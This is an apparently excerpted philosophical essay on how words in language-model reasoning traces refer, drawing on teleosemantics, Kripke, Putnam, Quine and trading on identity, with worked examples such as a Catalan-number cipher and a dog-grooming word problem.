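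Papineau's test gives a clear result for the end of Mia's trace. The model responds to "So the dog costs 42" by answering 42 to a question about the total, which succeeds only if the total is 42. The sentence is therefore true and about what Mia pays. The test doesn't settle the first sentence, because the model responds by adding 12, which succeeds whether the phrase stands for the grooming bill or the running total. To separate these readings, we could put the food first in the problem. A model that uses the phrase for the grooming bill would still write "the dog costs 30", while one that uses it for the running total would write "the dog costs 12" and later "the dog costs 42".

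### Swampman, and Shea's reply

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of a human being. This Swampman would talk and behave like anyone else. But he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on a strict historical theory his words and thoughts have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

The equivalent for language models would be a model whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match an existing model's exactly. The two would write the same traces and give the same answers, but a historical theory would attribute content only to the original's. (A downloaded copy is a different case, because copying passes the history on.) Piantadosi and Hill would attribute the same content to both models. They hold that we can't determine a model's meanings from its architecture,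 training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. A teleosemanticist would object that this examination always leaves out the history on which content depends.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also bases content on function but requires much less history. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content. His internal states would acquire it once he began to deal with his surroundings, learn from feedback and settle into successful habits. Functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution. A swamp model with frozen weights wouldn't learn just by answering questions, but it would presumably start to acquire functions if developers trained it further, or kept it because it answered well.

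On Shea's view, content comes from a relation between internal states and the world that explains why the system succeeds. One such relation is structural correspondence, the way distances on a map match distances on the ground. Correspondences are easy to find, so Shea requires that the system exploit them, meaning that its success depends on them. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On this account, the model misrepresents the board if its activations encode a white square as black and it predicts an illegal move as a result.

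Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics and its rivals explain which content a state has only by assuming that the system already represents things. If so, we might learn from a training history that "the dog costs" stands for the total rather than the grooming, assuming it stands for something, but not why it stands for anything at all.

### Notes on a whiteboard

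Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens in functional terms without taking sides between these theories. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she came in. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results and leave out the mental steps that produced them. She might also use abbreviations or apparent gibberish that would mean something specific to her ten seconds later. Someone else reading the board might misunderstand it completely.

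In the view that Levy and colleagues call State over Tokens, the tokens of a trace carry state from one pass of the model to the next. This state has to contain whatever the next computation needs, but it doesn't have to record how earlier computations went or use symbols in their ordinary sense.

They demonstrate this with the Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems. The sequence begins with C(0) = 1, and each later number is a sum of products of earlier ones:

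C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

The first five numbers are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. The sixth is C(5), so a machine that has written the first five calculates

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

It writes 42 at the end of the list and gives 42 as its answer.

Now take a second machine that adds ten to everything it writes. For the same question it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts ten from every number on the list, applies the Catalan rule, and adds ten to the result:

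T(n) = 10 + [T(0)−10]·[T(n−1)−10] + … + [T(n−1)−10]·[T(0)−10]

For the sixth number, this gives 10 + (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1) = 52. The machine then subtracts ten one last time and outputs 42.

The two lists have the same structure: every token on one has a counterpart on the other, and the second machine passes from 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 to 52 exactly when the first passes from 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to 42. Some versions of conceptual role semantics are purely internal. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport defends one on which an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. If the system consisted only of the tokens on the list, 24 on the second list would have the same role as 14 on the first, and that role would not determine whether it stood for fourteen or twenty-four. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about structure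 in general. Different sets of things in the world can stand in the same relations, so the relations don't determine which set the symbols refer to.

It might seem that arithmetic settles it, because a machine that applied the Catalan rule to 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 at face value would write 1002 next, not 52. But this only excludes one combination of code and rule. Two others fit the list perfectly:

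- The tokens stand for numbers ten lower than they appear, and the machine follows the Catalan rule.
- The tokens stand for the numbers they appear to, and the machine follows the rule for T, which generates numbers ten higher than the Catalan numbers.

Comparing each machine's last token with its answer shows which code the machine uses, since the answer has to be in ordinary notation for the user to understand it. When the user asks for the fifth Catalan number, the first machine stops at 14 and answers 14, while the second stops at 24 and answers 14. When the user asks for the sixth, the second machine stops at 52 and answers 42. On teleosemantic accounts and on Shea's, the question matters too, because the machine's job is to find Catalan numbers. The token 24 helps the second machine do this by recording that the fifth Catalan number is 14.

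Someone could still say that 24 stands for twenty-four, and that the machine works with numbers that are ten too high and corrects them at the end. This differs very little from saying that 24 stands for fourteen, because on either description the token carries the information that the fifth Catalan number is 14 to the next step. The content is therefore about as determinate as we could ask, but a casual observer's reading of the list, on which the fifth Catalan number is 24, cannot be right.

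Levy and colleagues conclude that the text people read and the state the model uses are completely different kinds of thing. This conclusion is stronger than their example supports, because the state in the example has a familiar kind of content in an unfamiliar code.

A list can also hide what its tokens do. There is another way to calculate Catalan numbers, which multiplies the latest one by a fraction that depends only on its position:

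C(n+1) = C(n) × 2(2n+1)/(n+2)

From 14, this formula gives 14 × 18/6 = 42. A machine that used it would write the same list as the first machine, but after writing 14 it would not use the earlier numbers again. To find out which method a machine uses, we could change the 2 on its list to a 3 just before the last step. The original method would then give 47 (the middle product becomes 3×3), and the shortcut would still give 42. Block has this kind of difference in mind when he counts what *would* have happened as part of a symbol's role.

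### Rabbits and quus

The two readings that fit the shifted list are a small case of a problem that W. V. Quine raised in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two always occur together. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she could translate the speaker's expression for "the same as" as "part of the same animal as" instead, and the odd reading would still fit. In the Catalan case, we can likewise change what the numerals stand for as long as we change the rule to match. Quine thought that nothing would settle such choices, and that there was no fact about which translation was correct.

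The same thing can happen with logic. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for true and false. Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each of which is high or low, and the output is high only when both inputs are. The device computes "and" if high stands for true, but "or" if high stands for false. The pattern of inputs and outputs fits both interpretations, so something outside the pattern has to distinguish true from false. For people, that something might be that they act on what they take to be true.

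Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a related problem about a single word. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. She might have meant addition by "plus", or she might have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both. Her dispositions don't obviously settle which she meant, because she is also disposed to make mistakes, and a list of the answers she would give doesn't show which are mistakes. The same doubt can arise about a trace. The second Catalan machine's code might be "ten too high", or it might be "ten too high for numbers up to 100, and twenty too high above that". The six tokens it has written fit both codes, because the first Catalan number above 100 is the next one, 132.

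One reply appeals to causal structure, since we can look inside a machine to see whether anything in it corresponds to the odd exception. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round as they do on a clock. Modular addition resembles quus, since it agrees with ordinary addition until the total reaches a limit. Someone who saw the network do only small sums couldn't tell that it wasn't adding in the ordinary way. Researchers who examined its activations found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added by moving round it, which explains why totals wrap at the limit. Earlier in training, the network had only memorized examples, and there may have been no good reason then to say that it was following one rule rather than another that agreed on those examples.

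Kripke anticipated replies of this kind. A machine can break down, and its structure alone doesn't determine which behaviour counts as a breakdown. Selection can supply the missing standard, as Millikan argues in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). Male hoverflies chase females by following a steering rule. Their ancestors' behaviour also fits endless other rules with exceptions for situations that never came up, but only the rule without the exceptions explains how those ancestors caught their mates. Similarly, if a clause about numbers above 100 never affected an answer during training, it could not help explain why training kept a code.

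These replies work best against outlandish interpretations. Goldstein and Levinstein mention toads whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies. Evolution favoured those states because flies are food. On Karen Neander's account, which they cite, the states represent small, dark, moving objects, but other teleosemanticists would say that they represent food. Both interpretations are based on selection, but they differ over which part of the causal story determines what the states represent. The rival readings of Mia's first sentence are at least as close together as these. Selection can rule out reading "the dog costs" as "the dog costs, unless it is Tuesday" without settling whether the phrase refers to the grooming or to the running total.

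### When prediction and reward pull apart

A reasoning model has at least two selection histories. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict what people write, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adjusts it to reach right answers. For most words in most traces, the two histories presumably assign the same content, because writing "Amy has 70" when Amy has 70 is both what a person would do and a good way to get the answer. They assign different contents to "So the dog costs 42." A person who wrote that would normally be giving the price of a dog, so the sentence is false if pretraining fixes its content. If RLVR does, "the dog costs" may be a label for whatever amount the model has reached, which would make the sentence true.

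One reason to look to pretraining for the words' functions is that it has shaped how the model uses every word. But Millière and Buckner doubt that predicting the next token can, by itself, give a network the function of representing the world. The function it most obviously gives the network is the linguistic one of tracking how people write about dogs, rather than tracking dogs themselves. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Mollo and Millière that later training can make up for this when it favours factually accurate outputs. Mollo and Millière were thinking mainly of training on human preferences, but a program that checks answers also rewards the model for getting a fact right, which in Mia's problem is the total. RLVR could therefore give the network a function that concerns what Mia pays, but it wouldn't help give it one that concerns the price of her dog.

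In biology, later selection can determine a trait's function even if the trait first had a different use. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, but we still say that a swift's wing feathers are for flying, because flight is the reason they have kept their present form. By analogy, if RLVR has put an old phrase to a new use, the new use should determine what the phrase stands for.

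But because RLVR rewards whole responses, it also reinforces words that contributed nothing. Genes can spread in a similar way, by being next to a useful gene on a chromosome, and this doesn't give them a function. If "the dog costs" survived only because the mistake was harmless, RLVR hasn't given it new content. A penalty like the one in *Tulu 3* also helps preserve the habits of pretraining.

What "the dog costs" refers to depends on why the model still uses the phrase. Suppose the problem gives the dog its own price, say 200 dollars, and the model still writes "the dog costs 42" for the total. We could replace "the dog costs" with "Mia pays" in many such traces. If the model's later steps went wrong more often after the replacement, and if earlier versions of the model had become more accurate as they adopted the odd phrase, then training would have favoured the phrase because it helped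 the model. A teleosemanticist should then say that it refers to the total. If the replacement made no difference, reward probably did nothing to favour the odd label over the ordinary one, and the words have only the function they acquired in pretraining. In intermediate cases, the theory may not determine what the phrase refers to.

A conceptual role theorist could ignore most of this, because on that view the phrase's meaning depends on how the model uses it now, whatever caused that use. The two approaches would differ over a phrase that the model consistently uses for the total but that reward never favoured. On the conceptual role view the phrase would mean the total, while on the other view using it that way would be a habitual mistake.

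### Is English the cheapest code?

Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that pretraining makes ordinary meanings the easiest ones for a model to use. A network trained on human text has already learned to continue "14" and "costs" in ways that suit their usual meanings. An elaborate code would conflict with what the network has learned, or would need extra computation to write and read. The second Catalan machine, for example, has to subtract ten from every number before it can do anything else and add ten back afterwards, with no benefit. Since each pass of a model can do only a limited amount of computation, training for correct answers would favor dropping such a code, or never developing one.

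They offer this as a hypothesis about what is likely, not what is possible, but it is still a good argument against wholesale ciphers. It also gives functional accounts a reason to agree with the English reading most of the time, because the easiest way for RLVR to get right answers may be to have the model use words for the same purposes people do.

The argument that ordinary meanings take less computation does much less to rule out small departures from them. If a trace calls Mia's total "the dog", the model doesn't have to decode the phrase, because the number is right beside it and the question is still available to identify what the number is for. Finding a better phrase might even take more computation than repeating the old one. Where a careless label requires no extra computation, the argument gives no reason to expect the model to avoid it.

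## What do externalist accounts say the tokens refer to?

On a functional account, "the dog costs" could stand for Mia's total because of what the phrase does inside the model. Externalists look instead at where the model got the word "dog" and what people used it to refer to. If a model inherits its words from people, it may also inherit what they refer to, however oddly it uses them. This would make the content of a trace very stable, since a word has the same history in the last line as in the first. It would also make some traces false, since "So the dog costs 42" would be about the price of a dog rather than Mia's total.

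### Chains and experts

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) describes how people can use a name to refer to someone they have never met. Somebody first fixes the reference, either by pointing at the thing or by giving a description that it satisfies. Parents name a baby, for example, then their friends pick up the name and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone far along the chain may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, and may be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, but she still refers to Feynman when she says "Feynman" because her chain leads back to him. Kripke thought that words for natural kinds work in much the same way. We can imagine someone introducing "gold" for whatever substance makes up certain samples, long before anyone knows what that substance is.

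Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word must refer to beeches. This is partly because she relies on experts who know the difference, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

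Suppose developers on the two planets trained models on their own planet's text and ended up with identical weights. The models would write the same traces, but "water" would refer to a different liquid in each, and examining the activations could not show which. Cappelen and Dever say explicitly in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that what a symbol refers to doesn't depend on how it figures in a network's calculations.

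### How a model could inherit reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a friend called Luke texts you those very words. Luke is wrong, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. The ants aren't wrong, because their tracks aren't about anyone. The argument then goes roughly like this:

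1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although all he has ever read about Peano is one short, false sentence.
2. So reference doesn't require true beliefs about Peano, experience of him, or an ability to tell him from Gödel.
3. What Luke has and the ants lack is a place in a speech community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.
4. The text that a model learns from has this history too, whether or not the model has any access to it.
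5. If the model belongs to the speech community, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to a speech community, though they think taking part in ordinary conversation counts in a model's favour. They answer the objection that members must also draw the right inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, by saying that models are best at learning connections between words. They also accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave its words indeterminate. For example, "boot" means footwear in Toronto, but in London it can also mean the luggage space of a car.

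Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach a similar result without treating the model as a member of a linguistic community. On their view, the model's words refer in the way copied words do. A very simple program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand will mostly reproduce passages from its training text, and a copied sentence about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. They think that even a program that draws single words at random can produce a "Shakespeare" that refers, because the word derives from inscriptions that referred to him.

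Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* defends inheritance for names and paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual samples. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Koch also includes "tiger", "money" and even "point guard". In Mia's trace, the defense covers "dog" and probably "food", but it doesn't obviously cover "costs", and it doesn't cover "so" or "the".

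Cappelen and Dever depart further from the human case. They think existing theories of reference include features that belong only to human communication, and that we should remove these before applying the theories to machines. They are left with the principle that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a body of information the system received in training. "Peano" would refer to Peano because he is the main source of what people have written under that name, including the mistakes.

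### Does reference need an intention?

Kripke's account requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as her source did, and models may not meet this condition. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build on this condition. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that models have none. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it's an animal, but everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention seems to decide what "bat" means. Or take "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own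 them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can decide between these readings, so if a model produces the sentences, there is no fact about which reading is right. They extend this to every word, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages.

These intentions needn't be conscious. Children have them, in that a child has a concept that goes with a word and explains why she says it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even this. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, which often aren't units of meaning, and the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans. They add that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. The model also picks each token partly at random. A person hesitating between two phrases is usually choosing how to express one thought, but a model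 choosing between "the dog" and "Mia" after "So" may be choosing between a false sentence and a true one.

The point about vectors holds only for a token's initial vector, since the later activations at "bat" can differ after "cricket" and after "cave". Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves define an implicit belief about a word's meaning as an internal state that corresponds to the word and models what it contributes to a sentence. We need experiments to find out whether a model has such states, since we can't tell from how it splits up text.

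Their argument against Lederman and Mahowald has a similar weakness if we use it against externalism generally. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so they conclude that its outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. But Putnam's twins also make the same sounds for the same internal reasons, and nobody concludes from this that their words don't refer.

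### Replacing the speaker's intention

Koch replies by separating learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so a later use keeps the usual reference unless the speaker intends to depart from it. But when someone learns a name, something has to connect her future use of it with other people's past use. An intention does this in people, and Koch thinks design does it in models, because developers build them to use words as they are used in the training text. Millière and Buckner report a more radical reply from Pepp, who uses examples of children and involuntary reference to argue that mechanical repetition is enough for reference.

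*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* locates the relevant intention in the system's designers. The essay rejects Koch's chains because training treats people's posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. (The comparison seems unfair, because training retains enough about how people use words to reproduce that use, and a count of "and"s does not.) But the essay holds that a machine's output can still be true or false if its makers designed it to produce truths. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees is right or wrong, although it intends nothing. Similarly, if a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, even if nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

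This reply suits a model's final answers better than its traces. A trace may be meant for people to read, like a thermostat's display, or it may only be part of the mechanism, like the current in the wire behind the display. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for using language consistently in its traces, which suggests that the developers wanted people to be able to read them, but R1-Zero had no such reward. If the answer depends on designers' intentions, a sentence that is a claim in R1's trace might be only a by-product in R1-Zero's.

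### One referent, several profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference but thinks that a chain from word to thing leaves too much out. "Paris" can refer to the French city as the capital of France, the home of the Louvre or the scene of the 2015 attacks, and it can also refer to a town in Texas. A chain may connect the word to the French city, but it doesn't explain how a speaker or a model uses the right associations in a given sentence. Rhee proposes that an expression refers through a "referential profile", an organized set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections that direct its use towards one thing. People build profiles partly from perception and memory. A model could have at most a derivative profile, which training extracts from human text and stores across many weights and activations.

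The proposal helps with traces because it allows a word to behave differently from step to step without changing its reference. In Mia's trace, the dog might first be something to groom and then something to feed, but it would be the same dog. Reference also stays the same when a trace moves from Paris the capital to Paris the home of the Louvre, but not when it moves to Paris, Texas. Rhee's test is whether speakers would count these as the same thing and accept corrections on that basis. The test gives clear results for cities. For "the dog costs", which moves from a grooming bill to a total that includes the bill, we would need to know which corrections the model would accept, and the words in the trace don't show this.

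### Writing for no audience

The bank's message and Luke's text have readers, but a trace usually has none apart from later passes of the same model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for writing without an audience in mind, though they still require the writer to believe her words have a certain conventional meaning. She also needs some idea of how other people, or her future self, will interpret them.

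On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, a speaker can't mean something by her words if she has no reason to expect her audience to understand it. Sita can't say "There is something in the boot" to Canadians in Toronto and mean the trunk of a car. But if she is writing a note to herself, she can use "boot" to mean anything that she will recognize later. The person at Levy and colleagues' whiteboard is in the same position. So if intentions determine meaning, and if models have intentions, we should most expect words to depart from their English meanings in private traces.

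Causal theories give the opposite result. When Luke writes "Peano" in his diary, the name refers to Peano, just as it does in a text message. Similarly, the words in a trace that nobody reads have the same history as those in a published one. But the theories don't treat all the words in a trace alike.

### Inherited names and kind terms

Causal theories work best for words that a model learned from its training text, such as "Peano", "water" and "beech". But many of the names in a trace come from the question. The training text mentions many people called Mia, but not the Mia with the dog in the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem with the name "Muhammad". If the dominant source of the name in the training text is a famous boxer, then on a causal theory, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

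In the example of the two Samuels, the bank's "Samuel" refers to whichever man filled in the form that led to the message. This suggests that the "Mia" in a trace refers to the Mia in the question, because the model got the name from there. Koch allows for this kind of borrowing and notes that it normally lasts only for one chat. If a question mentioned two women called Mia, the trace's "Mia" would refer to the woman whose mention led the model to write the name. Researchers could look for that mention by changing one mention at a time.

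In the trace for Sullivan and Koller's grooming problem, "the cost of the dog" is $100. If "cost" and "dog" inherit their English reference and combine as they do in English, the phrase stands for the price of the dog at every step. The trace then has stable content, but the problem doesn't support the claim that the dog's price is $100. A person who wrote the trace would probably have had the groomer's fee in mind. Kripke distinguishes what a speaker has in mind from what her words refer to, and Koch defends only the reference of the words, as do Mandelkern and Linzen. Their arguments therefore give no reason to read the phrase charitably, as standing for the fee.

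### Terms introduced within the trace

A model might write "Let x be the number of friends Amy has". The training text contains many uses of "x", but tracing them back doesn't lead to any particular referent. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They point out that models also seem to name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn in keyboard characters. Copying can't explain this because there was no earlier use to copy.

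"Let x be" is the easiest case, because the trace supplies a description and Kripke allows descriptions to fix reference. Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name this way and a user could then adopt it. In the problem about Lily and Amy, x would be 70. If the model had written "Let x be Lily's total friends" and then used x as 100, x would still be 50, and the later line would be a mistake because of that definition.

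But deciding what a word will stand for may require an intention. Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald accept this and credit models with intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of their behaviour. This is a large concession for a view that began with copying. If models have such intentions, they presumably have them for existing names too, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. Pepp instead suggests a more basic ability to have an object in mind, which a model might get from processing its input and its own text.

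It is harder to determine what "the second approach" refers to, even though every word in the phrase is inherited. Suppose a trace tries substitution, then factoring, and then substitution again with a different variable. "The second approach" could be factoring or the new kind of substitution, depending on how we count, and we can't determine which from the history of the word "second".

Causal chains give almost no help with the word "this". English speakers pass on a rule for using it, roughly that it refers to whatever the speaker is picking out, so the chain doesn't begin with any particular object. When a trace contains "This contradicts the earlier result", "this" might refer to the last line, the last calculation or the whole approach. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that there is no fact about which. An externalist could say that it refers to whichever part of the earlier text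 caused the model to write the word. There would be a fact about what caused it, but several parts may have contributed, and the externalist would need a reason to choose one.

### Words whose use has moved

Gareth Evans used the name "Madagascar" to raise a problem for Kripke. The name once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, and other people followed him. Polo intended to use the name as his informants did, so on Kripke's condition it should still refer to the mainland, but it now refers to the island.

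Kripke replied that Polo had a general intention to use the name as others did and a particular intention to refer to the island, and that the second can override the name's link to its earlier referent as the new practice takes hold. Evans thought instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. On this view, "Madagascar" came to refer to the island once most of what people believed about "Madagascar" came from the island, even though nobody had decided to change what the name referred to.

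Suppose that RLVR has led a model to use "the cost of the dog" for whatever bill a problem asks about. Koch's argument allows two readings of this case. He says that people keep a borrowed reference unless they intend to depart from it. If the same is true of models, and if models have no intentions, as he assumes, then a model can never lose a reference it has borrowed, and each of these uses is a mistake. But he also lets the model's design take the place of an intention, and he grants that someone could train a system to depart from human use. RLVR isn't meant to produce such a departure, but apart from penalties like the one in *Tulu 3*, it does little to prevent one. If the model's design has to preserve the chain of reference, the chain may break during this training.

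Evans's theory allows the reference to change, but applying it to a model means deciding what counts as information. Koch suggests statistics about the words that surround a name in human text. RLVR adds no human text, so on this version it can't change what a word refers to. Cappelen and Dever's principle covers information given in training more generally, which could include the word problems used in RLVR. If we go by quantity, several thousand word problems will never outweigh everything people have written about buying dogs. But the amounts in the problem may already be the dominant source if we go by what guides the model when it writes the phrase. The same phrase could then refer to a bill in a word problem and to the price of a dog in a conversation about pets.

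It also matters that other people took up Polo's mistake. If he had been the only one to call the island "Madagascar", we would say that he had the wrong name for it. A child who calls every four-legged animal "dog" doesn't change what the word refers to, however consistent she is, because English speakers go on using it for dogs and correct her. When nobody reads a trace, only later passes of the model rely on its odd phrases, although the habit could spread if developers train other models on the same traces. On a social theory like Putnam's, this is a good reason to say that "the cost of the dog" keeps its English reference and that the model misuses it. Someone who counts the later passes as a community of users could say that the reference has changed. We can't decide between these views from a single trace like the grooming one, because we would have to distinguish even a regular new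 use from a slip.

The theories therefore settle different parts of a trace:

| What determines reference | Inherited names and kind terms | Terms introduced in the trace | Words whose use has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that the design maintains (Koch) | Same reference as in the training text | Settled where the trace gives a clear description; open for "this" | Unchanged, or open if later training can break the chain |
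| Dominant causal source (Evans; Cappelen and Dever) | Settled where one source dominates | Open, since training supplies no source | Can change, but with no agreed threshold |
| The speaker's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No reference | No reference | No reference to change |
| The designers' intentions (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*) | Settled if the developers designed the trace to state truths | Open | Open |
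| Referential profiles (Rhee) | A derivative reference | Depends on the surrounding text | Open where a new profile might mean a new referent |

The argument in a trace often depends on words whose reference is not the most secure. Few readers will wonder whether "dog" means dogs. They are more likely to lose track of "x", "this" or "the cost of the dog", for which the causal theories either give no answer or keep the reference stable by counting some of the steps as false.

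## What makes a later step about the same thing as an earlier one?

The history of a word may settle what it refers to, but an argument often depends on something else as well, which is that two words refer to the same thing, whatever that thing is. A great deal of reasoning has this form:

a is F
a is G
So something is both F and G

Suppose a trace contains the premises "Rex needs grooming" and "Rex needs food", and the conclusion "Some dog needs both grooming and food". The conclusion follows only if both occurrences of "Rex" refer to the same dog. If the first refers to Mia's dog and the second to her neighbour's, both premises can be true and the conclusion false.

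### Trading on identity

The Rex argument relies on every use of "Rex" referring to the same thing, but doesn't include this as a premise. The philosopher John Campbell called this "trading on identity" in 1987. Goodman's *Trading on Identity and Singular Thought* contrasts such arguments with ones that use two terms, as in "a is F; b is G; so something is both F and G". Even if a and b are the same thing, the two-term argument isn't formally valid unless we add the premise that a = b.

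Campbell was discussing names and similar terms, but Goodman points out that descriptions work the same way. The inference "The H is F; the H is G; so something is both F and G" is just as valid, and also relies on an identity it doesn't state. This matters for reasoning traces because many of their key phrases, such as "the cost of the dog", are descriptions.

We might try to make the first argument safer by stating the identity. Call the two occurrences Rex₁ and Rex₂:

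1. Rex₁ needs grooming.
2. Rex₂ needs food.
3. Rex₁ is Rex₂.
4. So some dog needs both.

But line 3 contains new occurrences of both terms, and it helps only if its "Rex₁" refers to the dog in line 1 and its "Rex₂" to the dog in line 2. If we always had to state sameness, we would need further premises to link line 3 to the first two lines, and those premises would contain new occurrences that also needed linking. So an argument can rely on a stated identity only if some occurrences already count as about the same thing without a further premise.

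Kit Fine's *Semantic Relationism* (2007) calls this relation coordination. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, but someone who understands "Cicero was an orator and Tully was honest" can still sensibly ask whether one man was both. They can't sensibly ask this about "Cicero was an orator and Cicero was honest" if they understand it and the name is used in the ordinary way. The names all refer to the same man, so their individual referents can't explain the difference. Fine concludes that coordination is a fact about the pair of occurrences. If he is right, a list of the referents of every word in a trace could still leave out the coordination that its argument needs.

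The rules of a formal language guarantee that a repeated symbol keeps its referent, but English has no such rule, as the two dogs called Rex show. Even coordinated steps can form an invalid argument. "If Rex is wet, he has been to the groomer; Rex has been to the groomer; so Rex is wet" is about one dog throughout, but it commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Unnsteinsson (2024), in *Inference and identity*, thinks that philosophers have made too much of the regress. Suppose someone believes that a is F, that b is G, and that a and b are different things, but still concludes that something is both F and G. Her reasoning is mistaken given her own beliefs, even if a and b are in fact the same. If she had believed that they were the same, her reasoning would have been fine. Her belief about identity therefore helps explain whether the inference is good. In Unnsteinsson's view, the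 regress threatens only written arguments, because written lines need someone to interpret them. In a mind, the belief could be a rule built into the system rather than an extra premise.

A trace is written down, so the regress applies to its text on either view. Even if a model added "this is the same dog as before" to every line, a reader would still need to know which dog "this" and "before" referred to. Whatever coordinates the occurrences must therefore lie in how a reader, or the model, processes them.

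### Pavarotti in two places

Paul Boghossian's best-known example concerns an opera fan called Peter, who once saw Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo. Someone then secretly moves Peter to Twin Earth, where everything looks the same, and he lives there for years without noticing. He goes to concerts by Twin Pavarotti and buys his albums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* sets out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

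1. Pavarotti has swum in Lake Taupo.
2. Pavarotti sang at yesterday's concert.
3. So someone who sang at yesterday's concert has swum in Lake Taupo.

If content depends on a thinker's surroundings, the first line seems to be about the singer Peter remembers from Earth, and the second about the one he heard yesterday. The argument then equivocates, and Peter can't discover this by thinking harder, because the two uses of the name seem the same to him. In Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, the word that shifts is "water". Peter reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore got wet. But his first premise may be about the liquid on Twin Earth and his second about the liquid on Earth.

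Boghossian sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- A rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter can't avoid this one by reflection alone.
- Peter is rational.

We normally distinguish people who reason badly from people who reason well but lack information. Peter seems to lack only information, yet on this account he commits a textbook fallacy.

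The example is fanciful, but Boghossian notes that the problem would be common if words got their content from local experts, as some externalists hold. People would then learn different concepts for the same word whenever they moved between communities. Language models learn from many communities at once. Suppose a trace reads, "The tank holds 10 gallons. The car does 30 miles to the gallon. So it can go 300 miles." If the first figure comes from a British manual and the second from an American test, the car can go about 360 miles, because a British gallon is a fifth larger. The arithmetic is correct, so you can't find the mistake by rereading the trace unless you know where the figures came from.

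Some philosophers accept that this can happen to a rational person. For example, de Sá Pereira holds that Peter is blind to the reasoning he is performing. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye think Peter is rational because he has good reason to treat the two uses as uses of one concept. Boghossian replies that this treatment can't be a further belief, since that belief would have its own concepts, and we could ask whether those were the same too.

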